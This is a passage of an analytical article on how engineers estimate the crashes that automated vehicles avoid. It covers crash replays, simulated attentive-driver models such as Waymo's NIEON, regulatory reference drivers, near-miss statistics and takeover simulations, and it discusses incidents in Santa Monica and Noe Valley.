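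The 11% is a reason for caution about the injury-risk curves, because someone died in the original crash. The victim may have been unusually frail or unlucky, or the reconstructed speed may have been too low. An injury-risk curve gives an average across people, so the same victim might have faced a risk well above 0.7% in the milder collision.

The system avoided 32 crashes as responder, 20 of them without urgent braking or steering. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that the original drivers may have missed an early chance to slow down, perhaps because they were distracted, but acknowledge that inaccurate reconstructions could also have made the crashes look easier to avoid. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have hidden the danger.

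The comparison is only with drivers who crashed, many of whom police had reported as impaired. Scanlon and colleagues later studied the 16 replays in which Waymo's system had entered a conflict. They found that the system prevented 12 crashes and that NIEON, the simulated attentive driver, prevented 10.

### Why the mix of crashes matters

Kovaceva and colleagues replayed a much larger set of crashes for PROSPECT, a European project that developed emergency braking and steering to protect cyclists and pedestrians. A human drives the car, and the system acts only when a collision is close. Replaying crashes with such a system is simpler because the car follows the human driver's original course until the last second or two.

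The researchers took their cases from an in-depth study of German crashes. These are some of the results for one version of the braking system:

| Scenario | Crashes | Avoided | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns left, cyclist oncoming | 131 | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Car turns right, cyclist crosses from the right | 496 | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Cyclist crosses from the left | 216 | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| Cyclist crosses from the right | 244 | 50.8% | 49.2% |
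| Pedestrian crosses from the right | 342 | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| Car turns right, cyclist going the same way | 143 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| Pedestrian crosses from the right, view obscured | 216 | 22.2% | 77.8% |

The system avoided 59% of the crashes across all 1,934 replays. It avoided 69% of the crashes with cyclists but only 36% of those with pedestrians, so the same software would avoid a smaller share of crashes in a city where more of the victims were pedestrians.

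When the view was obscured, the share of crossing-pedestrian crashes that were avoided fell by more than half. Waymo's system avoided all ten pedestrian crashes in which it was the responder, but the replays could have left out vehicles that blocked the original driver's view. Although the simulator included fixed objects such as trees and buildings, a van that hid a pedestrian would be missing if the police file didn't mention it.

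PROSPECT also tested prototype cars on a track with dummies, and the cars avoided a collision in all 44 tests. Kovaceva and colleagues combined these results with the replays by giving each track test the weight of two simulated crashes. In the replays of one scenario at 15 km/h, the system avoided 20 crashes and failed to avoid 11. Adding a single successful track test raised the number avoided to 22 and the estimated chance of avoidance from about 65% to 67%. No track test matched the scenario of a pedestrian with an obscured view, in which the system avoided the smallest share of crashes.

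### Replays by other developers

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published similar results with less detail. Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) reported that the company studied 32 fatal truck collisions between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022 and judged 29 of them relevant. In *Preventing fatal collisions*, Beuse (2023) wrote on Aurora's behalf that "none of these fatal collisions would have occurred" if its system had been in control.

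In all 29 cases, Aurora's system replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, so the result is comparable to Waymo's 52 out of 52 when it replaced the initiator, not to its 82% as responder. Beuse doesn't give results for individual crashes or explain how Aurora aligned the vehicles. Aurora still repeated the claim in *Driverless Not Ruleless*, its 2026 call for federal rules on autonomous vehicles.

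Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) covers 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California and includes replays in which the system had to respond. Aurora concluded that its system "would not have caused any of the fatal collisions", which is a weaker claim than that it would have avoided them all. The company changed details of the crashes, in one case to make the situation harder, so these are more tests inspired by real crashes than replays of them. Transport Topics has reported that Aurora also simulates crashes that led to large court judgments against trucking companies.

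Zhou's work is a replay by someone outside the company that built the system. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, drove the rear vehicle in rear-end conflicts. Zhou took the range of speeds, gaps and braking from the filmed crashes and combined them into 60,480 versions. Zhou's search method was meant to find the versions in which Apollo crashed or came close without running them all, and it found about 97% of the crashes. This shows more about where Apollo fails than a list of crashes it avoided would.

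### How a 90% success rate can overstate the gain

Replays include only situations in which a human driver crashed, so they leave out the far more numerous ones in which people avoided a crash but the system might not.

Suppose drivers in a city face 10,000 dangerous encounters a year and crash in 100 of them. Engineers replay the 100 crashes, and the system avoids 90. But the system also crashes in 40 of the 9,900 encounters that human drivers handled without crashing, perhaps because it misreads a hand signal or stops unexpectedly.

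| Encounters | Number | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers crashed | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Human drivers coped | 9,900 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

If the system avoids 90 of 100 reconstructed human crashes but has 40 new crashes of its own, the replay shows a 90% reduction when the real reduction is 50%. With 90 new crashes, there would be no reduction.

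Replaying only past crashes can make even an ordinary driver look excellent. Suppose human drivers go through 10,000 encounters, each with a 1% chance of a crash purely through bad luck, and 100 end in crashes. If another human with the same 1% risk replayed those 100, we would expect only one crash, so the replacement would seem to prevent 99% of them. But we would also expect the replacement to crash in 99 of the other 9,900 encounters, for the same total of 100. Real crashes are not pure luck, since a drunk driver might well crash again. Still, some of the benefit in any replay comes from rerunning only the encounters that ended in crashes.

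Crash rates avoid this problem because they count every crash, old or new. They also give some support to the Chandler results. On the road, Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes has been at intersections, and the fleet still has many crashes in which another vehicle rear-ends one of its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and judged that the company probably could not have prevented most of them.

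In the simulations, Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, but on the road, Teoh and colleagues judged the system the primary or possible primary contributor to ten crashes. Scanlon and colleagues had warned that an automated system might fail in ways that human drivers don't, and that people might misread what it was about to do.

### Fixed paths and familiar tests

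Keeping the other vehicle on a fixed path usually makes the test harder for the system, because real drivers often brake or swerve before a collision. But the simulation can also miss new crashes. If the automated car brakes hard, a driver behind may hit it, and the simulation won't include that driver unless the police file recorded one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which used similar simulations for moments when a test driver took over, cautions that these simulations predict what could have happened, not exactly what would have.

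The other driver's decision may also have depended on how the person the system replaces was driving. For example, a driver may turn left after misjudging the speed of an oncoming car that is well over the limit. If an automated car had been approaching at the limit, the driver might have judged the gap correctly and waited if it was too small. The replay makes the driver turn anyway, so it tests the system in a conflict that might never have arisen.

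Claims Journal (2021) noted that the Chandler study was not an independent assessment. As a precaution, the outside engineering firm that reconstructed the crashes did not know who would run the simulations or why. But Waymo researchers chose the alignment method, ran the company's software in its simulator and scored the results.

Developers also use known crashes to improve their systems. Waymo considers every crash it learns about for its library of test scenarios, and Beuse describes training Aurora's system on thousands of variations of common crash types. A high score on crashes that engineers used for development is weak evidence of how the system would handle new ones. An independent tester could keep some crashes secret until the final test.

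### Crashes that nobody has had

One response to the selection problem is to generate new crashes automatically. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo varies the details of known conflicts and creates synthetic ones to look for unforeseen failures. CrashAgent, which Li and colleagues built to turn crash reports into simulations, can add road users who were not in the original crash. But *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) argues that it is still unclear whether simulations built from written reports are realistic enough to support safety claims.

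Generated crashes can be unrealistic in ways that distort test results. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found that two earlier methods produced vehicles that kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas real drivers mostly brake. A system might fail to avoid such a vehicle and still do well in traffic. CrashSim, their tool, finds a real crash that resembles a given traffic scene and uses its timing and movements to guide the crash it generates. They tested five driving programs on more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes generated this way. These scenes separated good programs from bad ones more clearly than ordinary driving scenes did.

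A large set of difficult scenes still doesn't give a crash rate, because nobody knows how often each scene would occur. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates continuous traffic, so the system meets both encounters that people handle well and ones they don't. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so faulty sensors can't have caused the crashes.

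Such a rate is only as reliable as the simulated people in the other cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes simulated drivers who sometimes stop paying attention. The frequency of these lapses was adjusted until the rate, types and locations of the simulated crashes matched police records from Michigan. This makes the human errors more realistic, but the records describe crashes between human drivers, so they can't show how people would behave around a driverless car.

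## Comparing the system with a simulated human driver

An automated system that does better than the drivers who crashed in Chandler, many of whom were impaired, may not do better than a sober, attentive driver. No such driver was in the car, so engineers simulate one with a driver model, a set of rules for estimating when a person would react to a conflict and how hard they would brake or steer. Engineers can apply the same rules to a reconstructed crash, an invented test or a real collision involving a driverless car.

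### When the clock starts

The simplest models use a fixed response time for every driver. Traditional figures range from about 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake to 1.5 seconds for one surprised by an intrusion. These figures come from controlled experiments, in which the researcher knows exactly when the signal to brake appeared. Traffic often has no such signal. If a van creeps forward at a junction for two seconds and then turns, a driver who brakes as it enters the lane seems slow if response time is measured from the van's first movement, but very quick if it is measured from the turn.

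Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, proposed starting the clock at the first surprising evidence. The driver begins with an expectation, such as that the van will wait, and gives it up as evidence accumulates that the van is turning. An analyst marks when the surprising evidence starts and when it ends. The interval between them is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts the response from it with a straight line:

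response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Suppose the intercept is 0.3 seconds and the slope is 0.8. If the van swings across the road abruptly, with a ramp-up time of 0.5 seconds, the predicted response time is 0.7 seconds. If it edges out over 2 seconds, the prediction is 1.9 seconds. Raising the intercept by 0.2 seconds would make both responses 0.2 seconds slower, which is roughly like choosing a slower driver from the population.

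Analysts mark the two moments by hand, following written guidelines for each type of conflict, so the result depends partly on their judgement. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops ways to calculate surprise based on how far another road user departs from expected behaviour.

### How NIEON brakes and steers

Waymo uses this method to set the response time of NIEON, its model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo fitted the line to crashes and near-crashes in which human drivers were looking at the road.

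Once NIEON responds, its deceleration increases by 30 metres per second squared every second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes about 0.28 seconds. From 35 mph, it stops about 17 metres after it starts to brake. In the hypothetical junction crash, the van turned when the car was 26 metres away, so NIEON would have about 9 metres in which to respond. It would avoid the van by braking alone only if it responded within about 0.58 seconds.

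The model can also swerve, steering towards a point 4 metres to the side of its original path. Waymo took the model's limits on sideways acceleration mostly from human near-crashes. For each conflict, the engineers simulate braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. They discard any swerve that leaves the road or hits a fixed object such as a sign or kerb.

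Waymo's routine tests count the best of the three results as NIEON's. This choice makes the model harder to beat, because a real driver has to choose a direction without knowing how it will turn out. NIEON also never looks away from the road, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists.

The model uses a single response time, but attentive people's response times vary. If a driver must respond within 0.58 seconds to avoid hitting the van, and 40% of attentive people would do so, then a system that stops has prevented a crash that the other 60% would have had. A model with a response time of 0.6 seconds would count the whole crash as prevented, and one with 0.55 seconds would count none of it.

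### The results for Chandler

In 16 of the Chandler replays, Waymo's system had to brake or steer urgently in response to another road user. Scanlon and colleagues reran these replays with NIEON replacing the system when the conflict began.

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Crash less severe than the original | 4 | 5 |
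| Crash no less severe than the original | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system and NIEON both avoided all seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and head-on traffic. They differed in the nine conflicts at intersections, where Waymo's system avoided five and NIEON avoided three. In all six of NIEON's crashes, someone had turned left across the car's path, and in three of them NIEON had not started to brake or steer before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the system's advantage mainly to its earlier responses.

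A slightly different set of crashes could have erased a lead of two in 16. The results for severity are more consistent, because Waymo's system either avoided or reduced the severity of each of the six crashes that NIEON had. If the two were equally good, the system would have about a one in 64 chance of doing better in all six.

The estimated benefit in these conflicts depends heavily on the choice of reference driver. All 16 original drivers crashed, NIEON crashed in six of the replays, and Waymo's system crashed in four.

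| Reference driver | Reduction in crashes | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original driver | 75% | 93% |
| NIEON | 33% | About 56% |

The last figure compares the risk that remained, which was 7% of the original for Waymo's system and 16% for NIEON. An attentive human could therefore also have provided most of the benefit in the Chandler conflicts. The system reduced risk further than such a driver in the simulations, but this additional reduction was much smaller than the headline one.

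### A pass mark for new software

Waymo also uses NIEON to test software before it carries passengers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for the company's services in San Francisco and central Phoenix, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and the system met the requirement to do at least as well as NIEON in each group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury.

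In the serious-injury test, a simulated collision counts if the estimated risk of serious injury is at least 1.5% for a child on foot, 5% for people in vehicles, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo also gives NIEON a shorter response time in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles, so the system has to do better in those conflicts to match it.

Waymo concentrates on scenarios that are neither easy nor impossible for NIEON, the simulated human driver, because these can distinguish good performance from bad. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show how many crashes the system would avoid. The tests also leave out the risk that a car behind will hit the Waymo after it stops.

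### The speed that the model inherits

NIEON's main limitation is that it takes over at the automated car's speed and position. It can show whether a person would have reacted better in the same emergency, but not whether a more careful person would have been driving more slowly or farther from the danger. Scanlon and colleagues call the emergency response collision avoidance and the earlier caution conflict avoidance.

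In an invented case, a child steps out 6 metres in front of a car, and every driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The results depend on both the response time and the speed beforehand:

| Driver | Speed before | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at about 11.6 mph |
| Attentive human at the same speed | 17 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at 17 mph |
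| Attentive human who had slowed down | 12 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at about 10 mph |
| Automated system that had slowed down | 12 mph | 0.5 seconds | Stops about 1.3 metres short |

If the simulated human is given the system's speed, the comparison covers only the top two rows, and the system does much better than the human. But a human who had slowed to 12 mph hits the child at a lower speed than the faster system does, despite taking twice as long to respond. If the system had also slowed to 12 mph, it would not have hit the child.

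One of the Chandler replays had the same problem. The original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. Waymo's system approached at the limit, so NIEON did too. NIEON couldn't brake below the original driver's impact speed, and its estimated injury risk was slightly higher. The simulated attentive driver appeared to do worse than the original driver only because it started from a higher speed.

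Because NIEON inherits the system's behaviour, the comparison can also understate the system's benefit. In 20 other Chandler replays, Waymo's system responded early enough to avoid an emergency, and the method credits NIEON with avoiding it too. A real attentive driver might have missed the early signs and entered some of those conflicts. The comparison can therefore favour or disfavour the system, depending on whether the system approached the danger less or more cautiously than a good driver would have.

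A change to the system's ordinary driving can also change NIEON's score. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, an earlier version of Waymo's software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. A new version braked sooner and harder, and had more simulated collisions. NIEON's results also changed, because the new behaviour affected when the model began evasive action, and the new version still passed. NIEON is therefore not a fixed standard, even if its response time and braking stay the same. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* cites these scenarios as an example of how hard it is to compare software versions.

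### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stated that she had come out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

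Waymo said this demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its system. The published speeds suggest that the system responded sooner than the modelled human. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car braked over about 3.6 metres and the human would have braked over about 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, that 2.3-metre difference corresponds to a head start of 0.3 seconds. With NIEON's more gradual build-up of braking, the head start would be about 0.25 seconds.

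But the claim depends on the starting speed. If Waymo used the model as its papers describe, the simulated human also approached at 17 mph. A human who had been driving more slowly would have had less speed to lose and more time to brake.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The automated car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The car hit her near its right headlight. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the impact. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it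 released these findings in March 2026.

At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped in time. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car that can slow from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance can, with the same braking, stop from nearly 16 mph in that distance (17² − 6² = 253, and 16² = 256). If the model's attentive human driver takes at least half a second to respond, that driver would also have stopped before reaching the girl when approaching at 12 mph. These calculations assume that she would have been in the same place, though a slower car would also have given her more time to get across.

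NHTSA raised the same issue when it opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was close to the school at drop-off time and children were present. NHTSA noted that a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It is also examining how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it follows posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

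Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported both public calls for Waymo's suspension and support from local safety advocates. The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* asked whether it was reasonable to expect an automated vehicle to avoid accidents that a human would probably have had. The question is based on the premise that a human would have hit the girl, which Waymo's comparison supports only for a human driving at 17 mph.

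The available evidence indicates that once the girl appeared, the system probably reduced the impact more than an attentive person driving at the same speed would have. It does not establish whether a careful person would have driven past the queue more slowly. A survey of speeds on 24th Street at drop-off time would help establish how fast local drivers usually go there, but regulators would still have to decide how slowly a careful driver should go.

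### Reference drivers in regulation

United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) calls it the first regulation for a system that fully takes over driving for part of a trip. The regulation requires such a system to reduce risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. To help authorities decide which crashes that driver could have prevented, it includes two driver models. The models, neither of which can steer, deal with a vehicle cutting into the lane, a vehicle leaving the lane to reveal a slower one, and a vehicle ahead braking.

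One simulated driver, the competent and careful driver model, uses fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, it does not respond to the other car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The model then allows 0.4 seconds for recognising the risk and another 0.75 seconds for starting to brake, and it brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. Its deceleration reaches 7.6 metres per second squared 0.6 seconds after braking starts.

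This delay of 1.15 seconds is the same for a gentle lane change and an abrupt one. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, the car's side is 0.475 metres from the lane marking when the delay starts. If the car is drifting sideways at 0.4 metres per second, it has almost reached the marking when the model can first brake. At 1.2 metres per second, it is already 0.9 metres past the marking.

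The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars will go and brakes in proportion to the risk. It slows gently, at up to 4 m/s², when a conflict may be developing, and brakes at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. Unlike NIEON, it therefore includes some of the caution a good driver shows before an emergency.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes NIEON's braking as similar to that of the UN's competent and careful driver model, which came from Japan. Both increase their braking steadily up to a maximum, but NIEON's builds up more than twice as fast. From 17 mph, NIEON stops about 4.5 metres after it begins to brake, and the UN model about 6. If an obstacle appeared 12.5 metres ahead and both took a second to respond, NIEON would stop 0.4 metres short and the UN model would hit it at about 9 mph. An automated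 car that stopped in time would be credited with preventing a crash if it were compared with the UN model, but not if it were compared with NIEON.

Britain's legal standard of "careful and competent human drivers" includes anticipating hazards, so it covers the approach to a conflict as well as the emergency response. An assessor applying it to the Santa Monica collision would have to consider whether 17 mph was a suitable speed, which Waymo's comparison takes as given. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) is an attempt to make this standard measurable. Until assessors have an agreed method, they could reach different conclusions about the same approach speed.

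### Testing the models against real drivers

A reference driver is useful only if it behaves like the people it is meant to represent. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both UN models on 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in. The events came from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. The researchers removed the human driver's braking from each event, held the car's speed constant and used the model to determine when the car braked. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

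| Result in the 38 near-crashes | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in braking time | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |

The competent and careful driver model crashed three times in situations where ordinary volunteers had avoided crashing. In all three, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the model does not behave like a competent and careful driver. A regulator who relied on it could excuse an automated system for a crash that a competent person would have avoided.

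The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash, but it may be too cautious. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver did in five events, and in one it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues point out that such a model might avoid a crash after a sudden cut-in only because it had already slowed for an earlier, harmless movement. The regulator would then class the crash as preventable even though a competent driver might not have prevented it.

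The choice between these models can determine whether an automated system appears safer than a human driver. A system that crashed in one of the 38 events would have two fewer crashes than the competent and careful driver model, but one more than the Fuzzy Safety Model or the volunteers.

The comparison favours the volunteers somewhat, because the sample contains only events in which they avoided a crash. Replaying only fatal crashes creates the opposite bias. However, the researchers' initial pool of 685 cut-in events included only three crashes, so the choice of sample doesn't fully explain the volunteers' success. The sample also left out drivers who were distracted or who steered instead of braking, and 38 events of one type can't establish how the models perform in other types.

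NIEON needs the same kind of test. Its response times come from real conflicts and vary with how quickly the danger develops, which addresses the main weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the UN models. But Waymo built NIEON and uses it to judge its own system. Independent researchers could check it by applying it to crashes and near-crashes that Waymo did not use to fit it and comparing when it brakes with when the human drivers braked.

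Models with a single response may not suit some conflicts. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes how drivers who face an oncoming car in their lane tend to wait before they act. The other driver may still return to the correct lane, and an early swerve could put both cars on the same side of the road. A model that counts the wait as slow reaction time would misjudge a driver who waited deliberately.

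Researchers are also trying to model how people choose a manoeuvre, a step NIEON skips by testing all three manoeuvres. Earlier experiments had concentrated on when drivers respond, so Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator in *Looking for an out* to study how people choose and carry out an evasive manoeuvre. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) proposes a single model of how drivers avoid collisions. Four of its contributors worked for Waymo, which also paid Delft University of Technology for part of the research.

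The European project BERTHA has developed another set of driver models, this time to represent the diversity of human driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). Simulating a range of drivers could show what share of people would have avoided a particular crash, and how much of the difference between drivers came from their speed beforehand.

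## Looking for traces of avoided harm in near misses and takeovers

Engineers can put a simulated driver into a real conflict only if someone has recorded it. When no crash followed, the record is usually of a near miss, a conflict that came within some measured margin of a crash, or a takeover, in which a person on board took control from the system. Unlike a crash rate, each record describes a particular occasion when a crash might have happened, but it is not enough by itself to establish that one would have.

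### Measuring a near miss

Researchers commonly use three measures:

- Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept to their present speed and path.
- Required braking is the deceleration a vehicle would need to avoid the collision.
- Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

In the hypothetical junction scene, the van turned when the car was 26 metres away and travelling at 35 mph, or about 15.6 metres per second. The time to collision was therefore 26 ÷ 15.6, or 1.7 seconds. In the version with the emergency stop, the car began to brake half a second later, with 18.2 metres left:

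required braking = speed² ÷ (2 × distance) = 15.6² ÷ (2 × 18.2) = 6.7 metres per second squared

The brakes could slow the car at up to 7 m/s², so it stopped with less than a metre to spare. In the version with the early slowdown, the car was 40 metres away and travelling at 20 mph when the van turned.

Suppose that the van takes 2.5 seconds to clear the car's path. The slower car arrives 2 seconds after that, so its post-encroachment time is 2 seconds. The car that made the emergency stop has to set off again, so its post-encroachment time might be 4 seconds.

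| Measure | Emergency stop | Early slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when the van turns | 1.7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Required braking | 6.7 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Post-encroachment time | About 4 seconds | 2 seconds |

Post-encroachment time makes the emergency stop look the safer of the two, because the measure includes the time the car spent standing still. It works better for conflicts in which nobody stops.

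Researchers count an event as a near miss when the time to collision falls below a cut-off, often 1.5 seconds. The emergency stop qualifies because the time to collision had fallen to 1.2 seconds when the car braked. That figure describes how close the car came to hitting the van, but whether a person would have hit the van still depends on the reference driver.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

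*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of near-miss measures, describes how researchers convert counts of near misses into estimates of crashes. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists also use to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a common version of the method. The researcher reverses the sign of each time to collision, so that the most dangerous events have the highest values, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the events beyond the cut-off. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero, so extending the curve to that point gives the chance that a near miss becomes a crash. The calculation doesn't need any crash records:

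chance of a crash per near miss = (1 + shape × cut-off ÷ scale)^(−1 ÷ shape)

The scale describes how far near misses typically go past the cut-off, and the shape describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. With a cut-off of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.3 seconds and a shape of −0.1, the chance is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about one crash per 1,000 near misses. (When the shape is zero, the formula becomes e^(−cut-off ÷ scale).) Small changes in the shape have large effects, as these results for 10,000 near misses show:

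| Shape | Time to collision below 1 second | Below 0.5 seconds | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,889 | 357 | 67 |
| −0.1 | 1,615 | 173 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 1,317 | 41 | 0 |

A researcher with only 100 near misses would expect 19, 16 or 13 of them to fall below one second, depending on the shape. Those numbers are too close to identify the right shape, yet the predictions range from 67 crashes to none.

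The method also assumes that crashes are the most extreme near misses. That is plausible for drivers who misjudge a gap, because some misjudge it slightly and a few badly. It is less plausible for a driver who never looks up from a phone, or for software that fails to recognise an obstacle. Neither would brake, so their ordinary near misses may be weak evidence of how often they crash. The method also requires near misses to be independent of one another and to come from stable conditions, but new software can change those conditions overnight.

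According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Anis and colleagues used recordings from automated vehicles' sensors to estimate short-term crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies an extreme value model to whole road corridors. These studies estimate how dangerous a road is. To estimate avoided crashes, a researcher would have to make the same extrapolation for human drivers and the automated fleet in the same places, then subtract one estimate from the other. The result would again be a total for the fleet. If one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash, a single near miss is weak evidence that a crash was about to happen.

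### Why early caution goes uncounted

Suppose the van turns in front of 1,000 cars that brake late and hard, and all of them stop in time. Their logs would contain 1,000 apparent rescues. If the same cars had slowed early, their logs would contain none, although the passengers would have been safer. A company that claimed credit for each rescue would reward late braking. A regulator that treated near misses as warnings would correctly prefer early braking, but could not count the crashes that early braking prevented.

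A low count of near misses can also result from poor detection, because the count usually comes from the car's own sensor data. If a car fails to detect a cyclist, it doesn't brake, and its log may contain no sign of the conflict. NHTSA is investigating a possible failure of this general kind, examining whether Tesla's driver-assistance system detects and responds properly to reduced visibility. The agency's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Cameras on drones or beside the road can record conflicts that the car doesn't detect, but only in the places they cover.

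### The Noe Valley stop

On a Friday morning in late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in Noe Valley, San Francisco, with her father. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* that a Waymo had begun to move from a nearby stop sign into the intersection. The father pushed her stroller forward and put himself between the car and his daughter. The car stopped about 13 feet away.

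The father believed he had narrowly saved her. He said the car had displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but that he did not wait to see whether it would stop. Waymo said that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

Maxwell doesn't give the car's speed. At 5 mph, a car thirteen feet (about 4 metres) away would have been 1.8 seconds from a collision and would have needed very light braking, about 0.6 metres per second squared. At 10 mph, it would have been 0.9 seconds away and would have needed 2.5 metres per second squared, which is still well within what a car can do. Only the faster approach would count as a near miss with a cut-off of 1.5 seconds.

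If a log showed the car setting off, detecting the child and stopping 13 feet short, the father could cite it as evidence that the car drove towards a toddler in a crosswalk, and Waymo could cite it as evidence that the car recognised a fallen child and stopped. The time of the braking command would show whether the car began to brake before the father moved. If it braked afterwards, engineers could rerun the software without his intervention to see whether it would have stopped for the girl alone.

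Even if the father had played no part in the stop, it would not necessarily count as an avoided crash. A careful driver might have stayed at the stop sign until the family had crossed, and the car prevented nothing compared with that driver. But it may have prevented a serious injury if the alternative was someone who pulled away while looking in the other direction.

A sudden stop can also be a mistake. Maxwell mentions a CBS News report about an empty Waymo in Denver that stopped suddenly in the middle of a street and set off a chain-reaction crash among three human-driven vehicles. Police found the Waymo not at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. An analyst who assumed that every hard stop prevented harm could count this one too.

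### Replaying a takeover

A takeover gives analysts a clearer counterfactual because they can ask what the system would have done if the person had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* applies this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and 2020.

Waymo gave its software the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the operator took over, and simulated what the car would have done without the takeover. If the simulated path overlapped with someone else's recorded path, the engineers could not assume a collision, because the other person had been reacting to the operator's driving. They therefore replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve in an emergency. If the simulation still produced a collision,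 the engineers estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

Waymo reported 47 contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 also happened in reality, but the operator had taken over and made the impact milder, so Waymo counted the more severe simulated version. In total, 20 contacts happened and operators prevented the other 27.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
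|---|---|---|
| Angled, mostly at intersections | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

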